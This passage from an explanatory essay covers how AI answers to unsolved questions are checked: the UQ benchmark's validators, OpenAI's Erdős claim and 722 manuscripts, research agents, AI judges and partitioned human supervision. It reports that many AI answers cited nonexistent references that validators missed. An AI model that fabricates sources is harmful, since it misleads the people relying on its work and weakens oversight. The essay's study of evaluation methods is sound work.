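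In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) test models on real unsolved questions. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept popular ones that had gone without any answer for at least two years. AI models and people then removed questions that were unclear, too easy or impossible to settle, which left 500.

Since there is no answer key, AI "validators" screen the proposed answers before experts look at them. The main validator works in three stages:

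1. It guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judges whether the whole answer is correct.

The model is run three times at each stage, and all three verdicts must be favourable. Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, which stood in for questions nobody has answered.

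| Validator | Verdicts that were correct | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, simple instruction | 24.0% | 14.3% | 96.9% |
| o3, simple instruction | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three stages | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| Two models, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

Only about 13% of the 500 answers were right, so a validator that rejected everything would have been correct about 87% of the time. The last validator's good result in the first column should be compared with that baseline. This strict validator is useful for producing a shorter list. It accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were right, but rejected 49 other right answers.

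The best model's answers passed the validator on 15% of the real unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People managed to check 91 of these questions and confirmed that ten, or 11%, had a correct answer. Many of the other answers cited nonexistent references that the validator had failed to detect.

The validator did much worse than the 31% that the o3 version reached on the stand-in questions. It may have been worse at judging unsolved questions, or fewer of the answers may have been right. On the stand-in set, the o3 version accepted 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right, the same error rates would mean that 11% of the accepted answers were right. Nobody knows how many of the rejected answers were correct, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

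A question that seems unsolved may also already have a published answer. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the published literature. Anyone who builds a test from open Erdős problems, as Epoch AI did with 68 of them, will also find it hard to tell which answers are new.

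### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough to publish. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings.

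Formal proofs in Lean cover only part of the collection. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI said that the model took 88 hours to find a solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of even the formally proved results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

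OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody has said how many of the rest an expert has read carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

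Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes a convincing but false proof for 2% of the rest. That makes 74 false proofs, or about a fifth of the 374 that look correct. Readers need to know about the failed attempts to estimate how much to trust a proof that looks correct.

Some of the manuscripts are hard to judge because they are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and the reply described it as a serious hallucination. That verdict is hard to use without knowing how often the same model rejects correct proofs.

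### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They knew the subject unusually well because they had spent months on the same questions.

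The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they abandoned promising ideas after small experiments and drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

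The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the human experts found, although it mixed the worst of them with minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally good. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish how accurate the AI reviews were.

Another way to choose an AI judge is to test whether it grades the same answer the same way each time. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, had two models grade each submission four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%, so the benchmark uses GPT-6 Astra. Its grades are easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong. On some decisions it was perfectly consistent partly because it always answered no.

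Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A single human verdict on an ordinary submission is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI judge is right.

### Slow, costly or impossible

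Most of these cases are hard to check, but people can still judge them. Mathematicians may need years to work through OpenAI's manuscripts, but they know what would settle each result. An expert needs several days to review an AI-written research paper. Passenger numbers eventually become available. More money, experts or time would help with all of these, and a method that saves time on them is useful even if it doesn't help with harder questions.

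Existing tests favour questions whose answers can eventually be verified. Nie and colleagues kept only questions that seemed to have an objective and verifiable answer, because otherwise nobody could confirm that an answer was correct. To test whether a rail line was the best use of a city's money, researchers would have to compare that city with one that built something else, and people would still disagree about how to weigh shorter journeys against higher taxes. If a forecast about the line depends on a pattern that people have no concept for, they may not recognise a mistake in the forecast even after the line opens.

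Some tasks fall between these extremes because no single expert can judge them but several experts can judge them in part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy using the judgments of experts who can only rule answers out. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert names one of the three wrong ones at random. If the system's answer is wrong, the expert will name it one time in three. So if experts rule out 10% of the system's answers, about 30% are wrong, even though nobody has identified any correct answers. But if all the experts believe the same false answer, they will never rule it out, and the estimate will count it as correct.
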